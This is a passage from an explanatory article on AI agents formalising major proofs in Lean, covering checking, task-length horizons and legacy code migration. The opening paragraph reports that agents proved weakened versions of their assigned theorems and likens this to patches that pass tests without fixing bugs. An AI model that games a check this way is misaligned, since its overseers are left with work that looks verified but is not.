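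Early on, agents often produced valid proofs of the wrong statements. An agent would add a condition that made its theorem easier, then prove the easier version. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on unproved conditions. A patch that passes the visible tests without fixing the bug fails in the same way. Prove2Me makes it harder for agents to prove an easier theorem instead, because each card sets the statement before anyone starts on the proof.

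On 13 October, progress nearly stopped. Dozens of agents wrote code all day, but the team completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks hid so many smaller problems that nobody could tell how much was left. Axiom broke them into smaller pieces and required agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result it needed. The original tasks were certainly large: 43.1 million lines over 380 tasks is about 113,000 lines each, more than 250 times the size of the average Prove2Me card. (Agents could split their tasks further, so the two units aren't quite comparable.)

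The published proof also contained mistakes. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. For example, one lemma was that two quantities are always equal, but an agent found a group for which they were 1 and 2. Replacing the equality with an inequality repaired the lemma but broke a later argument that depended on the equality, so the team had to extend another part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

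The most serious problem was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important tool in the classification. The proof assumed that a certain operation never leads outside a particular family of groups, and agents found an example where it does. Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is still true, but Axiom needed another way to prove it. It consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the mathematicians behind the original classification. The key idea came from a theory Solomon published in 1976, and the agents then proved a new theorem to complete the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that doesn't need the new theorem.

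Lean can't confirm that a definition means what mathematicians intend. This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers. But the classification depends on definitions of all the families and all 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's public repository, the team reviewed the project itself, so outside mathematicians still have to examine those definitions.

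Axiom has since repeated the approach on the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* reports that the result is 16 million lines long.

### What checking does to a long chain of steps

Under the formula *p*ⁿ, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 90%, the same as for an unchecked model that makes a tenth as many errors.

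Longer projects need much better checks. The last column has as many steps as the Fermat proof has theorems.

| Errors caught and repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 29,511 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 97% |

A careful reviewer might catch nine errors in ten, which is far too few for the Fermat proof. Lean's kernel is reliable enough because, unless it has a bug, it rejects every invalid proof.

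A check that reliable lets an agent retry until it succeeds, and keeps its mistakes out of the finished work. If an agent proves a card in half of its attempts, Lean rejects the failures and the agent tries again, so it needs two attempts per card on average, or about 59,000 for the whole proof. The failed attempts only use up time and tokens. Without the check, half of the cards would be wrong and later cards would build on them.

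With a strong check, the rest of the harness can be simple. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an elaborate agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

### How success falls with task length

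METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate on this curve is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

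In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. For an 80% success rate, the task length fell to 27 minutes. The agents in the proof projects used much newer models, so these figures are more useful for showing how success falls as tasks get longer than for setting a limit on what agents can do now.

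If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so the model failed more of the short tasks than a constant risk would imply, and fewer of the very long ones. One explanation is that some short tasks contain a step the model can't do, while some long ones are a series of easy steps.

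A time horizon also describes one agent working on one task. The Fermat team divided years of human work into thousands of small tasks and checked each one, so the project could be far longer than any single agent's horizon.

### The closest cases in old software

Decompilation turns a finished program back into source code. Hobbyists do this for video games whose makers never released the code, and it used to take teams of volunteers years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a program can compare the result with the original game. In the strictest form, an agent rewrites one function, compiles it, and checks whether the machine code is identical to the original's. If it is, the function behaves exactly like the original, including any unexplained oddities.

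That comparison works only when the goal is to reproduce the old program. A migration, which moves software to a new language, library or data format, is closer to what most companies need. The migrated software should behave mostly the same as the original, but its machine code will be different.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), by Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues, describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over 12 months. The migrations required 595 code changes and 93,574 separate edits. A language model generated 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations, but this figure is self-reported, and Google sells such models. The developers remained in charge throughout, so the study is better evidence for assisted migration than for agents working alone.

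Newer models probably do better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". To judge this claim, a buyer would need to know how large the migrations were, how many hours people spent on them, and how many defects reached users.

The proof projects had an automatic test of correctness and a written specification, both of which many legacy codebases lack. Lean also makes the effects of a change visible. After Axiom weakened its faulty lemma, Lean would have rejected any later proof that still needed the old version. In an old payroll system, a report might depend on the order in which a function happens to return its results, and nobody would discover that dependency until a change to the function made the report wrong.

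The mathematicians' 15,000 pages were an imperfect specification, but agents could recover from the errors by looking for another proof, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on what anyone decided in 1986. Nobody could work out the reason for the odd rounding in the invoice routine by looking for a proof. Axiom could also consult two of the original mathematicians, while the company with the invoice routine has nobody left to ask.

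Lean doesn't test whether code is easy to maintain, either. Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib would not accept the first Fermat proof in its current form, and the second proof is much shorter, which suggests that the first contained a lot of avoidable code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still includes advice for when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. Duplicate code doesn't harm a finished proof, but in a payroll system someone may later correct one copy and miss the other.

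A company can build part of the missing test itself. Before agents change the payroll system, it can save the inputs and results of several years of pay runs, then require the new version to reproduce those results. This would catch many accidental changes, and agents could run the test as often as needed. It wouldn't cover situations that never arose in those years. Where the old and new results differ, someone still has to decide whether the old one was a mistake.
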